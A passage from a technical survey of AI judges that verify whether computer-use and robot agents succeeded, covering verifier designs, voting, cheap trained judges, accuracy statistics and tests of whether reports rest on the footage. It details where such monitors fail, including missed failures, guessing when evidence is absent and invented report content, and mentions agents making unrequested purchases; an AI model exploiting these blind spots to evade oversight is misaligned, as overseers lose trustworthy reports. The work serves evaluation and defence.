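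The paper attributes the advantage to the design rather than to the model, but its tests with other models only partly support this. With GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier's agreement with people on Microsoft's runs reached a kappa of 0.53, compared with 0.31 for the WebVoyager judge using the same model. However, it also accepted 36% of failed runs as successes. The design improves agreement with people even with an old model, but keeping the rate of accepted failures near zero also requires a strict model.

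Rejecting a third of successes matters less for filtering training data than for measuring an agent's success rate. If an agent succeeds in half its runs, a verifier with the error rates from Microsoft's runs would report about 35%. The same design had a better balance of errors with GPT-5, accepting 5% of failures and rejecting 21% of successes, for a kappa of 0.72.

The researchers also had a coding agent try to improve the finished verifier. The agent's most useful change was to pass the checklist's score to the step that gives the final verdict. If a run has earned at least 95% of its points, the model must now name a specific critical problem before it can call the run a failure. Anyone trying such changes should repeat each test, because kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 with identical prompts.

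### Cropping the picture

The detail that shows whether a robot succeeded can be tiny, so Navasardyan and colleagues had a model choose where to look before it judged the attempt. The model receives four frames and the instruction, and draws one rectangle around the region that should show the outcome. The software crops footage from fixed cameras to this rectangle, but doesn't crop footage from moving cameras, such as those on the robot's wrist. The same model then judges the attempt with its usual prompt and number of frames.

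Of Gemini 3 Flash's 2,166 verdicts, cropping corrected 223 that were wrong and made 160 wrong that had been right. If cropping were equally likely to correct a verdict or make it wrong, a split this uneven would occur less than 0.2% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. Balanced accuracy rose by an average of 2.3 points across the thirteen collections that contain both successes and failures.

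The benefit of cropping varied a lot between collections. One set of simulated footage gained 10.7 points and accounts for about half of the net improvement. On the other twelve, the gain averaged about 1.7 points. Accuracy fell by 4.5 points on the footage of robots moving items between bins and by 4 points on a set of before-and-after images. Such losses could occur if the cropped rectangle leaves out the place where an object ended up, though the paper doesn't establish the cause. On assembly, where the models were weakest, cropping raised the score only from 0.567 to 0.591.

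Further tests with Gemma-4-31B-it as the judge suggest that cropping helps mainly by removing distractions. The researchers kept Gemini's rectangles but changed what the judge saw:

| What the judge sees | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full frame | 0.768 |
| The full frame with everything outside the rectangle blacked out | 0.784 |
| The cropped region | 0.787 |
| The cropped region enlarged to the size of the full frame | 0.774 |

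Blacking out the surroundings helped almost as much as cropping, even though it doesn't enlarge the object. Enlarging the crop removed most of the gain. These differences are small, but they don't support the idea that magnification explains the improvement. The choice of region also matters, since Gemma's score rose only to 0.775 when it drew its own rectangles.

### Choosing which moments to watch

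A model can also choose which moments of a video to examine, as in the agentic mode that Google announced for three Gemini Flash models in September 2026. Doshi and Lučić report cost savings of up to 66%, in addition to the gains in tokens and accuracy mentioned earlier.

PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens by up to 88%* (2026) points out that the best figures come from different tests. On one test with long videos, the mode cut the tokens per question from 397,600 to 47,700, and accuracy rose from 87.5% to 88.5%. The main benefit there was the token savings, which a team could use to watch more runs or to review doubtful ones a second time.

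Accuracy can improve much more when the decisive moment is brief, as in *VideoACE*, the test of fast movements. But the questions in that test gave the model something specific to look for. A monitor that must report anything unusual has fewer clues about which part of the footage to examine closely, so it could miss an unrequested purchase because nothing in its first sample of frames hinted at one.

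### Thinking longer

In *OSReward*, extra reasoning helped every judge the researchers tried it on, but helped the best ones least. The small model Qwen3-VL-8B gained 2.8 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and 0.4 points from a higher reasoning setting. GPT-5.5's score rose from 89.0% at its medium setting to 90.4% at its highest, or about 14 more correct verdicts out of 1,019.

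The small gains fit the earlier point that reasoning can't recover evidence that a judge misread or never saw. Sun and colleagues suggest that an explicit instruction to verify completion might help more than adding judges, but they didn't test this.

### Why a vote adds so little

In *OSReward*, a vote of the top three judges beat the best single judge by only about one point, at several times the cost. The judges tend to fail on the same runs, so voting corrects few of their mistakes. If three judges were each right 90% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 97% of the time.

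Yet for 99% of the runs, at least one judge in the pool gave the right verdict. A pool can reach such a figure without much skill, since a judge that always answers "succeeded" and one that always answers "failed" would together reach 100%. The pool contains judges not far from those extremes. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 99.8% of successes and GPT-5.2 rejected 92.2% of failures, so at least one of these two was right for about 95% of the runs. The 99% figure doesn't help with the difficulty of knowing which judge to believe on a given run.

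Sun and colleagues also report that the top judges agree with one another at a kappa of about 0.71. This is weak evidence of shared mistakes, because judges who are usually right will often agree anyway. Two judges with 90% accuracy and independent errors would reach about 0.64. The disappointing result of the vote is better evidence that the judges share mistakes.

The robot judges seem to share fewer errors. Navasardyan and colleagues measured the overlap between two models by dividing the number of attempts that both got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. The overlap averaged 0.28 across all pairs and was 0.27 for the two strongest models. The models' errors aren't independent, since two models that each got a random quarter of the attempts wrong would have an overlap of 0.14. But the three strongest models all got the same attempt wrong only 134 times.

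A vote of those three models still scored only 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best model alone, partly because the third model was much weaker than the other two. Even if their errors were fully independent, a vote of models scoring 0.77, 0.75 and 0.69 would reach only about 0.83. On assembly the vote scored 0.55, because a majority vote of models that are all close to guessing is also close to guessing.

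Agreement between judges is more useful as a filter. If several strong judges disagree on a run, a team collecting training data can drop the run, and a team evaluating an agent can have a person review it. The filter won't catch mistakes that all the judges make.

### Training a cheap judge

Sun and colleagues used such a filter to train OS-Shepherd, the small judge from *OSReward* that learned to reject more failures. Each training example contains a verdict and a strong judge's reasoning for it. In the second stage of training, most of the failed runs were ones that the model usually accepted but sometimes rejected when asked repeatedly, so training rewarded correct rejections that the model could already make some of the time.

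The hard runs show what the training changed. The cost in the table is the list price for judging all 1,019 runs.

| Judge | Cost | Accuracy, all runs | Accuracy, hard runs | Success recall, hard runs | Failure recall, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | $1.36 | 76.7% | 39.4% | 97.7% | 14.1% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | $1.36 | 86.1% | 60.2% | 66.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $2.02 | 87.0% | 57.0% | 86.0% | 44.4% |
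| GPT-5.5 | $45.44 | 89.5% | 67.3% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $86.04 | 89.7% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% |

OS-Shepherd caught four times as many of the hard failures as the model it started from. Its advantage over Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap general model, is less clear. Gemini costs 66 cents more, but it was slightly more accurate over all the runs and had higher balanced accuracy on the hard ones, at 65.2% against 61.9%. OS-Shepherd catches more of the failures, which matters most if the verdicts are used as rewards, and anyone can run it on their own hardware.

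The price difference is large at the scale of training. A modest reinforcement learning run, with 200 updates, 16 tasks per update and 16 attempts per task, needs 51,200 verdicts. By the paper's estimate, these would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8, $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $68 with OS-Shepherd.

A larger, 35-billion-parameter version did no better across all the runs (85.6%) and only slightly better on the hard ones (62.7%). Unlike the specialist robot detectors, OS-Shepherd kept its main improvement on unfamiliar tests. On two other collections of agent runs, it caught far more failures than general Qwen models, even much larger ones. However, its training labels came from other judges, so it may have learned their shared mistakes.

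### Looking at the computer itself

All of these methods fail when the recording doesn't contain the answer. For example, a recording may not show whether the agent saved the note it typed, but someone who can still use the computer can check by opening the file.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes VAGEN, a verifier that can examine the computer itself but tries easier sources of evidence first. It starts with the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions and observations, which leaves out the agent's plans. If that isn't enough for a verdict, VAGEN looks up earlier screenshots. As a last resort, it examines the computer by running commands, executing short programs or operating the screen. A command can show the size of a file, the value of a setting, or whether a program is running in the background. On Android phones, VAGEN can examine the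 device only by operating the screen.

Checking a task is often easier than doing it. An agent buying a book has to search a shop, place an order and pay, while a verifier only has to open the order page. In OSWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55.9% of tasks as an agent and was right 83.1% of the time as a verifier. On Android, the figures were 62.1% and 93.1%. The verifier also needed fewer steps. These percentages exaggerate the difference, though, because a verifier, unlike an agent, can succeed by guessing yes or no.

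### Deciding what to check and when to stop

In *VeriCUA*, one model decides what to check and another operates the computer. The first, called the Judge, turns the task into a list of conditions and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. The verdict is failure if any condition is violated and success if all are satisfied. Otherwise, the second model, called the Probe, inspects the live computer to resolve the remaining conditions. It has instructions not to finish or repair the agent's work. The Judge then decides again, and can use the Probe at most twice.

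The reliability of a report depends heavily on how the Judge words its request. If a task requires notes on every slide of a presentation, a single slide without notes proves that the agent failed. The trained Judge asked the Probe to look for such a slide, while GPT-5.4, in the role of the Judge, asked for a comparison of all the slides and never reached a verdict. In another case, the Judge had to determine whether a presentation feature was switched off. The Probe gave up after nine steps when it wasn't told which menu to check, but found the setting in two steps when the trained Judge named the menu.

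The researchers trained the Judge by comparing its verdicts with those of OSWorld's checking scripts. Skipping the Probe increased both the reward for a correct verdict and the penalty for a wrong one. This teaches the Judge to use the Probe when it is unsure and to stop when it has enough evidence.

On 414 desktop runs, the trained Judge's verdicts matched the scripts' 74.1% of the time without the Probe and 82.0% of the time with up to two rounds of probing. Most of the gain came from the first round. Smaller Probes worked just as well, so probing need not take much extra compute.

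| Judge | Desktop | Phone | Web | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with Probe | 81.9% | 64.0% | 58.5% | 68.1% |
| Small Qwen model with Probe, before training | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% | 69.6% |
| The same small model with Probe, after training | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% | 74.1% |

On desktop runs, the trained model only matched GPT-5.4, though its Probe used less than half as many tokens. Its higher average comes mostly from phone runs. Access to the device doesn't guarantee a better verdict, since GPT-5.4 with a Probe did worse on phones than an older method that used a small model and only the recorded screenshots (73.0%). Every method did poorly on web runs. The phone and web tests have just 100 runs each, so differences of a few points there could be due to chance.

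The desktop scores may also be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers kept only runs that ended the same way in six repetitions. The checking scripts they used as ground truth make mistakes too.

Better verdicts produced a slightly better agent. Before training, a small agent solved 123 of 280 desktop tasks within four attempts. It solved 128 after training on the untrained Judge's verdicts and 132 after training on the trained Judge's verdicts.

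### When there is nothing left to inspect

A verifier can examine a computer only while it is still in the state the agent left it in. For most stored recordings, that state no longer exists. Sun and colleagues give this as a reason why verdicts on existing collections have to come from the recordings themselves.

Repeating the agent's actions may not return the machine to the same state. A website can respond differently the second time, and two computers with identical screens can have hidden differences. A team can save a copy of the whole machine at the end of each run, but Cui and colleagues note that such copies are slow to restore and take up a lot of storage. The practical solution is to verify each run right after it ends, before anyone resets the machine.

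A verifier can disturb the evidence when it inspects the machine, for instance by closing a dialog or losing an unsaved edit. When Cui and colleagues want several verdicts on the same run, they restrict the verifier to read-only actions so that it can examine the same machine repeatedly without a reset.

Even a perfect inspection shows only the final state. If the agent did something and then undid it, as with the changed delivery address in the earlier example, the recording may be the only evidence.

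## How should its accuracy be measured?

Measuring a monitor's accuracy requires a set of runs with known outcomes. For computer use, the best way to get them is often to inspect the machine after each run. A short program can read a saved file or a settings database and compare it with what the task required. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) built such programs for 33 desktop applications and compared their verdicts with people's on 120 runs. The programs matched people's verdicts on 113 runs. An AI judge, which read the agent's text and chose which screenshots to examine, matched them on 95. Some errors are hard to see in a screenshot. For example, an agent might type two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, which looks almost right on screen but not in the file.

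The comparison favours the programs a little, because the researchers kept only tasks that a program can check. They left out 17 tasks with conditions such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right two boxes. In 450 trial runs on fairly easy tasks, the researchers traced 76 disagreements between the programs and an AI reviewer to bugs in the programs. Automatic repairs fixed 68 of these, and the programs' agreement with people rose from 85.2% to 94.1%.

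For robots and stored recordings, people usually have to supply the labels. In *OSReward*, three people labelled each run and wrote down their reasons, so that senior reviewers could compare them when the labels differed. The reviewers discarded 109 of the 1,128 runs because of remaining quality problems. This makes the labels cleaner, but a deployed monitor can't skip such runs. When the reviewers rechecked 373 candidates for the hard subset, they found 18 with the wrong label. Most of those candidates were runs the labellers had disagreed on, so the error rate elsewhere is probably lower. But unanimous labels were final, so most runs that had them were never rechecked.

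Labels also depend on what counts as success. Rosset and colleagues had an expert recheck 30 runs that the labellers of *AgentRewardBench* had called successes, and the expert counted eight as failures. In one, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot but chose one with a phone screenshot. The expert followed guidelines from Rosset's team, so some of the eight may reflect a stricter rule rather than a labelling mistake.

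### Agreement beyond chance

Two labellers who call nearly every run a success will agree most of the time even if neither pays attention. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of runs on which the two agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned labels at random in its usual proportions. The invented monitor from the start caught 12 of 20 failures and raised four false alarms on 80 successes. It was right on 88 of the 100 runs, so p_o is 0.88. It labeled 16% of the runs as failures, and 20% actually failed, so p_e is 0.16 × 0.20 + 0.84 × 0.80, or about 0.70. Kappa is then 0.59.

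Kappa depends on the share of runs that failed. If only 1% had failed and the monitor had kept the same two recalls, its accuracy would have risen to about 95%, but its kappa would have fallen to 0.17. This makes kappas hard to compare between collections with different failure rates.

A second monitor is a poor substitute for ground truth, because two monitors can have a high kappa (agreement beyond chance) without either being right. In *CUAAudit*, the kappa between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.66 on Windows tasks, where their accuracies were 71% and 75%. If each judged about half of the tasks complete, both were wrong on roughly 18% of all tasks, compared with 7% if their errors had been independent.

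### When labellers see the monitor's reasoning

Rosset and colleagues collected human labels for 106 web runs in two stages. The labellers first judged each run from the task, an unscored checklist and the recording. They then saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning, and could change their minds. They changed 34 of their outcome judgments (16.6%). Of these, 31 switched from success to failure, in agreement with the verifier. Two others also moved toward the verifier, and one moved away from it.

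The verifier's kappa with people rose from 0.39 on the first set of labels to 0.63 on the second, although its verdicts had not changed. It had rejected 62% of the successes according to the first set and 35% according to the second.

Many of the changes look like real corrections. One labeller described a run in which the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The labeller trusted the result because the agent had applied the right filters, but a cheaper car was visible in the list. In another run, the labeller had accepted a list of services at UPS locations because they sounded normal, although no screenshot showed them. Anyone can check objections like these against the recording.

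But in 33 of the 34 changes, labellers switched to the verifier's verdict, and the study had no comparison group. Some labellers might have changed their minds just from watching the run again, and some might have accepted a persuasive objection that was wrong. The researchers could have checked by showing some labellers false objections. The procedure also left errors in place when the verifier and the labellers both missed a failure, because nothing prompted anyone to look again.

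The second labels are probably closer to the truth, but the verifier influenced them, so they are a poor basis for scoring it. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, comparing its kappa of 0.58 in their main results with 0.53 to 0.57 between people. But the 0.58 was measured against the second labels. Against the first labels, the verifier's kappa was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between people. Plain agreement was almost the same in both comparisons, at 79% and 79.6%, but the verifier called so few runs successful that chance accounts for more of its agreement.

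The same effect explains why the labellers' kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53 after they saw the verifier's reasoning, even though they agreed with each other more often (82.5%, up from 79.6%). They now called more runs failures, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 0.53 to 0.63.

A team can benefit from a monitor's objections without letting them distort the monitor's score. It can score the monitor against labels that people gave before seeing the monitor's output. A separate reviewer can then settle the disagreements without knowing which side the monitor took. That reviewer should also check a random sample of the runs on which everyone agreed, because mistakes that the monitor and the labelers share don't show up as disagreements.

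### The mix of cases

Even with perfect labels, a lopsided test can make a useless monitor look good, as happened with RoboFAC-7B. In a balanced test by Navasardyan and colleagues, it recognized 100% of failures but only 6.7% of successes. They applied those rates to the 960 failures and 244 successes in the published test and got an accuracy of (960 + 0.067 × 244) / 1,204, or 81.1%. That is close to the published 80.6% and to the 79.7% that a monitor would score by always answering "failed". The published test of ViFailback, another robot failure detector, had 445 failures and 55 successes, so always answering "failed" would score 89.0%. That is one point below the published score of Qwen3-VL-8B, the general model ViFailback was built from.

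The mix of successes and failures can also determine which of two judges looks better. On the hard subset of *OSReward*, GPT-5.2 was right on 63.0% of the runs and GPT-4o on 39.4%, yet their balanced accuracies were 53.8% and 53.9%. GPT-5.2 scored higher because it leans toward "failed" and 70% of the runs were failures. Always answering "failed" would have matched the best judge on this subset. If 70% of the runs had been successes, and each judge had been as accurate on successes and on failures as before, GPT-4o would have led by about 24 points.

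### When failures are rare

The share of a monitor's alarms that are real depends on how often the agent fails. On the whole of *OSReward*, Claude Opus 4.8 correctly identified 88.9% of failures and 91.1% of successes. If a monitor with the same accuracy watched 10,000 runs, of which 1% failed, it would catch about 89 of the 100 failures. It would also flag 8.9% of the 9,900 successes, or about 881 runs, so only about 9% of its alarms would be real.

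| Share of the 10,000 runs that fail | Failures caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real | "Succeeded" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,445 | 445 | 91% | 89% |
| 10% | 889 | 801 | 53% | 98.7% |
| 1% | 89 | 881 | 9% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 889 | 1% | 99.99% |

A monitor like this can still save a lot of work when 1% of runs fail, since a person who reviews the 970 flagged runs instead of all 10,000 will find 89 of the 100 failures. It would be much less useful if every alarm stopped the agent. Catching more failures would barely raise the share of alarms that are real, which would be only 10% even if the monitor caught every failure. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 8.9% to about 0.9%.

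### Working back to the true failure rate

In the example, the monitor flags 9.7% of the runs although only 1% failed. If both recalls are known, one can work back from the alarm rate to the true failure rate. Let a be the alarm rate, r the failure recall and f the false-alarm rate, which is one minus the success recall. The alarms come from failures that the monitor caught and successes that it flagged, so for a true failure rate π,

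a = πr + (1 − π)f, and therefore π = (a − f) / (r − f)

With the numbers above, π = (0.097 − 0.089) / (0.889 − 0.089) = 0.01. This correction comes from epidemiology, where it is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for failure rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it for AI judges, estimating the recalls from a labelled set, and reporting a confidence interval with the result.

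When failures are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can greatly distort the corrected failure rate. If the false-alarm rate on the new runs is 9.9% instead of 8.9%, the formula gives a failure rate of 2.2%, more than twice the true one. With a false-alarm rate of 7.9%, it gives a negative number. Sampling error alone gives an estimate from the 440 successes in *OSReward* a margin of about 2.7 points either way, which becomes more than three points in the corrected failure rate.

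A team using this correction would need nearly 20,000 labelled successes to estimate a 1% failure rate to within half a percentage point. It could get the same precision by labelling about 1,500 random runs and counting the failures. The correction is worth using mainly when failures are common.

Even then, the recalls may differ between agents. Suppose two agents each fail 20% of the time, but the monitor catches only 70% of the second agent's failures because they look more like successes. A team that uses the first agent's recalls for both will conclude that the second fails 15% of the time and will pick it, even though it fails just as often and its failures are harder to see.

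*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case with real data. Two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam questions, and a larger model, Mistral Large, judged the answers. In biology, r − f was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The correction divides by this number, so at 0.09 it magnifies any error in the recalls about elevenfold. Sharing one set of recalls between the two models could make the better one look clearly worse. In Fiedler's simulations, the shared correction gave worse results than the raw verdicts when the judge was weak and its recalls differed greatly between models.

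Another method, PPI++, did better in the simulations. It starts from labels on the same agent's runs. Suppose people find that 12% of a labelled sample failed, while the monitor flagged 18% of that sample and 20% of all the agent's runs. PPI++ raises the 12% by a fraction of the two-point difference, choosing the fraction that leaves the least uncertainty. The method needs a fresh labelled sample for every agent, but a weak monitor harms the estimate less because the estimate depends mostly on the labels.

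No formula helps much if the monitor always misses certain kinds of failure. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for agents that handle transactions. It caught about a fifth of the known defect patterns, and in one part of the study it reported no defects at all. If a judge always misses four patterns in five, those defects can become common without raising an alarm, whereas a judge with an equal chance of catching any defect would eventually flag some if there were many.

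### When the monitor gives a confidence

Some monitors also give a confidence level with each verdict, which a team can use to decide which verdicts a person should review. This works only if the confidence reflects how likely the verdict is to be correct. A monitor is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the runs it rates as 80% likely to have succeeded did succeed. A team can check this by grouping runs by their rating and counting the successes in each group.

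The Brier score puts the errors into one number. For N runs with stated probabilities of success pᵢ and outcomes yᵢ, where 1 is a success and 0 a failure, it is

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The monitor's accuracy can be measured with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability of success it gave each run and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). If the monitor gives a run a 0.9 probability of success, the squared difference is 0.01 if the run succeeded and 0.81 if it failed. Lower scores are better, and a monitor that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

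*CUAAudit*, from March 2026, applied this score to five models that judged each task from its instruction and final screenshot. Checking scripts supplied the ground truth. The table shows three of the models.

| Model | macOS: accuracy | macOS: Brier | Windows: accuracy | Windows: Brier | Linux: accuracy | Linux: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 0.058 | 71% | 0.091 | 77% | 0.074 |
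| InternVL-2-8B | 85% | 0.097 | 69% | 0.142 | 72% | 0.118 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87% | 0.105 | 68% | 0.167 | 73% | 0.141 |

Qwen2-VL was slightly more accurate than InternVL-2 on macOS and Linux but had worse Brier scores on both, so the more accurate monitor doesn't always give more useful confidence estimates.

GPT-4o's result on Windows is surprisingly good. If its verdict changes at a probability of 0.5, every wrong verdict adds at least 0.25 to the sum. Its 29% of wrong verdicts would then account for at least 0.073 of the 0.091, so it was close to undecided nearly every time it was wrong. This result should be replicated before anyone relies on it. All five models are also very old by December 2026 standards, and a single screenshot provides much less evidence than a recording, so the results are weak evidence about current video monitors.

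A monitor can get a low Brier score without being able to tell good runs from bad ones. If 90% of runs succeed, a monitor that always gives a 0.9 probability of success is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.09, but it can't identify which runs failed.

Calibration also depends on the failure rate. Suppose a monitor is calibrated on a test where half of the runs fail, and it gives a run a 90% chance of having failed, or odds of nine to one. Where only 1% of runs fail, failures are 99 times rarer than successes, so the same evidence implies odds of 9 to 99, or about 8%. A team that sends every run above a confidence threshold to a human reviewer should set the threshold using runs with a realistic share of failures.

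### How many runs to label

A monitor that misses none of the n failures in a test could still have a true miss rate well above zero. If the runs are independent and the miss rate is m, the chance of no misses is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives approximately 3/n, the upper bound on the miss rate at 95% confidence. After 30 failures without a miss, the true miss rate could still be as high as 10%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 failures without a miss.

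The test also needs to include successes, because a monitor that calls everything a failure would miss no failures. The same 3/n rule applies to false alarms, where n is the number of successes.

If the monitor does miss some failures, the margin of error is roughly 2√(m(1 − m)/n). A failure recall of 88.9% has a margin of about 2.6 points when measured on the 579 failures in *OSReward*, and about nine points when measured on 50. Both rules assume independent runs. Three hundred failed attempts at opening the same drawer under the same camera provide much less evidence than 300 different failures, because a monitor that misses one of those attempts will probably miss the others.

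If 1% of runs fail, a team has to label about 30,000 random runs to collect 300 natural failures. Staging failures is faster, but staged failures seemed easier for the monitors in *FailBench* to detect. It is best to report accuracy on the two kinds separately, so that results on many staged failures can't hide a poor result on a few natural ones.

### Testing where the monitor will work

A monitor's score on someone else's footage is a weak guide to how well it will work on a team's own, since Gemini 3 Flash's scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 across the collections in *FailBench*. Testing a detector on footage from its own builders can also mislead, as it did with Guardian. A team should test the monitor on labelled runs of its own agents, using the same cameras or screens, tasks and prompt as in deployment.

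Simulated footage can help with a first selection of models. Navasardyan and colleagues found that the thirteen models they tested ranked almost the same on simulated footage as on real footage, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But on one of the two simulated collections, Qwen3-VL-8B beat the two models that were best overall.

Reviewing the alarms of a monitor in use shows how many are real but not what the monitor missed, so the team also has to review a random sample of the runs it didn't flag. In the example with 10,000 runs, the monitor left about 9,030 unflagged, and 11 of those were failures. A reviewer who checks 300 of the unflagged runs at random will probably find no failures. By the 3/n rule, up to 1% of the unflagged runs, or about 90, could still be failures. The monitor caught 89 failures, so its failure recall could be as low as 50%. To show that recall is at least 80%, the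 reviewer would have to check about 1,200 unflagged runs without finding a failure.

Reviewers can check a larger share of the runs where misses are more likely, such as long ones, as long as they record how likely each run was to be chosen. If they check one in three of the long unflagged runs and one in 50 of the others, each missed failure they find should count as three if it was in a long run and as 50 otherwise. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends this kind of weighting for AI systems that label online content. If the system makes more errors on risky or widely seen items, error rates from a conveniently chosen set will be wrong for the whole stream, and so will any correction based on them.

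The team should draw a new random sample whenever it changes the agent or the monitor's model or prompt, because any of these changes can shift both recalls. It should also draw one when the alarm rate suddenly drops, since the agent may have improved or may have started to fail in ways the monitor can't detect.

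## How can one test that a report rests on the footage?

A monitor can score well on labelled runs partly by guessing the usual ending. To find out how much of a report comes from the footage, a tester can change the footage and check whether the report changes to match.

| Change | What a monitor that uses the footage should do |
|---|---|
| Replace the footage with a black screen or an unrelated video | Answer that the footage doesn't show the task |
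| Play the footage backwards | Report the reversed actions, or that the video runs backwards |
| Swap two steps | Swap them in the report |
| Use a second clip that differs in one event | Change its account of that event and keep the rest |
| Cut an event out | Leave the event out, or mark it as an inference if the result is visible |
| Insert an event | Report the event |
| Add a false statement to the agent's text | Keep its account and point out the conflict |

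Some of a monitor's answers will change for reasons unrelated to what the footage shows, so each test needs a baseline. Lee (2026), in *Accuracy Without Grounding*, found that heavily compressing videos barely changed accuracy, although some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. A tester can set the baseline by counting how many answers change after a harmless edit, or when the monitor sees the same footage twice.

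### Blank and unrelated footage

Lee measures a model's dependence on video by subtracting its accuracy with a black screen from its accuracy with the real video. The invented monitor was right on 88 of 100 runs, 80 of which succeeded. If it answered "succeeded" every time it saw a black screen, it would be right on 80, so the footage would add only eight percentage points. Repeating the test with the agent's text included shows how often the monitor can reach the right verdict from the text alone.

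The gap between accuracy with and without the video depends on the questions as well as the model. In Lee's tests of three older open models, the video added 38 to 46 points on questions about the attributes of objects, but only 0 to 9 points on questions about timing. On one set of questions about scene changes, accuracy reached 86% with a black screen because the wording revealed the answer.

A large gap can also mislead. A monitor that refuses to answer when the screen is black gets no verdicts right in that test, so its gap is as large as possible. But it may still guess when ordinary footage lacks the deciding moment. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in two recent models. The table shows how often each model declined to answer.

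| Model and prompt | Blank video | Unrelated video | Real video that lacks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra, plain question | 73.0% | 58.9% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, plain question | 43.0% | 66.8% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, refusals and guesses allowed | 100% | 95.9% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, refusals and guesses allowed | 98.0% | 95.4% | 80.8% |

The last column uses different questions from the other two, so the comparison isn't exact, but the differences are large. A monitor in use will also process far more videos that lack one moment than entirely black ones. Since passing the blank test proves little, the test is best used to catch bad monitors.

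A monitor like GPT-6.1 Terra may write a report even if the recording fails to load. When Zhang and colleagues sent the model no video, it declined only 5.2% of the unanswerable questions, down from 47.9% with the video, even though the prompt asked for answers based only on the video. The software around the monitor should check that the frames arrived.

Models can also rank differently depending on how the video is altered. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) asked models which step in a cooking video came first or last, or what order the steps came in. They put the steps in an unusual order, blanked the video, or replaced it with an unrelated one. The table gives the share of correct answers; for a blank video, the correct answer was to abstain.

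| | Steps reordered | Blank video | Unrelated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.9% | 100% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1% | 9.3% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 24.5% | 56.8% | 27.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's wrong answers fit the usual recipe 68% of the time. A test with the steps in their usual order would have counted many of those guesses as correct.

### Changing the order

Shuffling frames is informative only if the right answer depends on their order, and in general video tests it often doesn't. In *What's the Catch?*, Hradil and Sánchez Villegas (2026) asked about order directly. In their test, TimeCatch, they showed a model four to eight frames and asked whether two neighbouring frames had been swapped. As a control, they replaced one frame with random noise and asked whether a frame was corrupted. The footage comes from four collections: simulated collisions in 3D (4,997 sequences)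 and 2D (858), real driving (696) and competitive diving (338).

None of the five open models, all with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, scored above 57.4% on swaps in the main test, where guessing would score 50%. People scored between 75% and 92% on a smaller sample from each collection. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B, the best model overall. In the main test, the models also received a short description of the scene, which might say which objects would collide. The last column shows results from a rerun without that description.

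| Footage | Noise frame | Swapped frames | Swapped frames, no description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D collisions | 93.3% | 51.9% | 58.9% |
| 2D collisions | 98.1% | 53.3% | 55.6% |
| Driving | 99.6% | 51.9% | 50.9% |
| Diving | 94.1% | 57.4% | 74.6% |

The noise control shows that the model looked at the frames, though noise is much easier to spot than a swap. On diving, removing the accompanying text raised accuracy by 17 points, so the text caused a large part of the failure. That text was accurate, which means even a true description can distract a model from the frames.

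Noticing an implausible jump is also a different task from reporting which of two events came first, so a model could fail TimeCatch and still order events correctly. The closed models that did well on *EvOrderBench* haven't been tested on TimeCatch.

### Changing one event

Paired clips, like those in *TimeBlind*, show whether a monitor's answer depends on the event or the setting. A tester who can see the model's answer probabilities can also measure how much they change between the two clips. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) does this for still images, using total variation distance, which is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 1 if they don't overlap at all. In one pair, the model judged the statement that a woman was wearing sunglasses next to a road sign. Editing out the sunglasses gave a distance of 0.996, so the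 model's answer clearly depended on them.

One can cut an event out of the footage and check whether the monitor reports it anyway. Sethuraman and colleagues cut an action out of each video and presented the rest as complete. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct sequence from four options 70% of the time, but only 38% of its written summaries were free of invented content. People scored 82% on the multiple-choice questions and 78% on the summaries. A monitor that writes reports should be tested on written summaries, because multiple-choice questions can miss much of the invented content.

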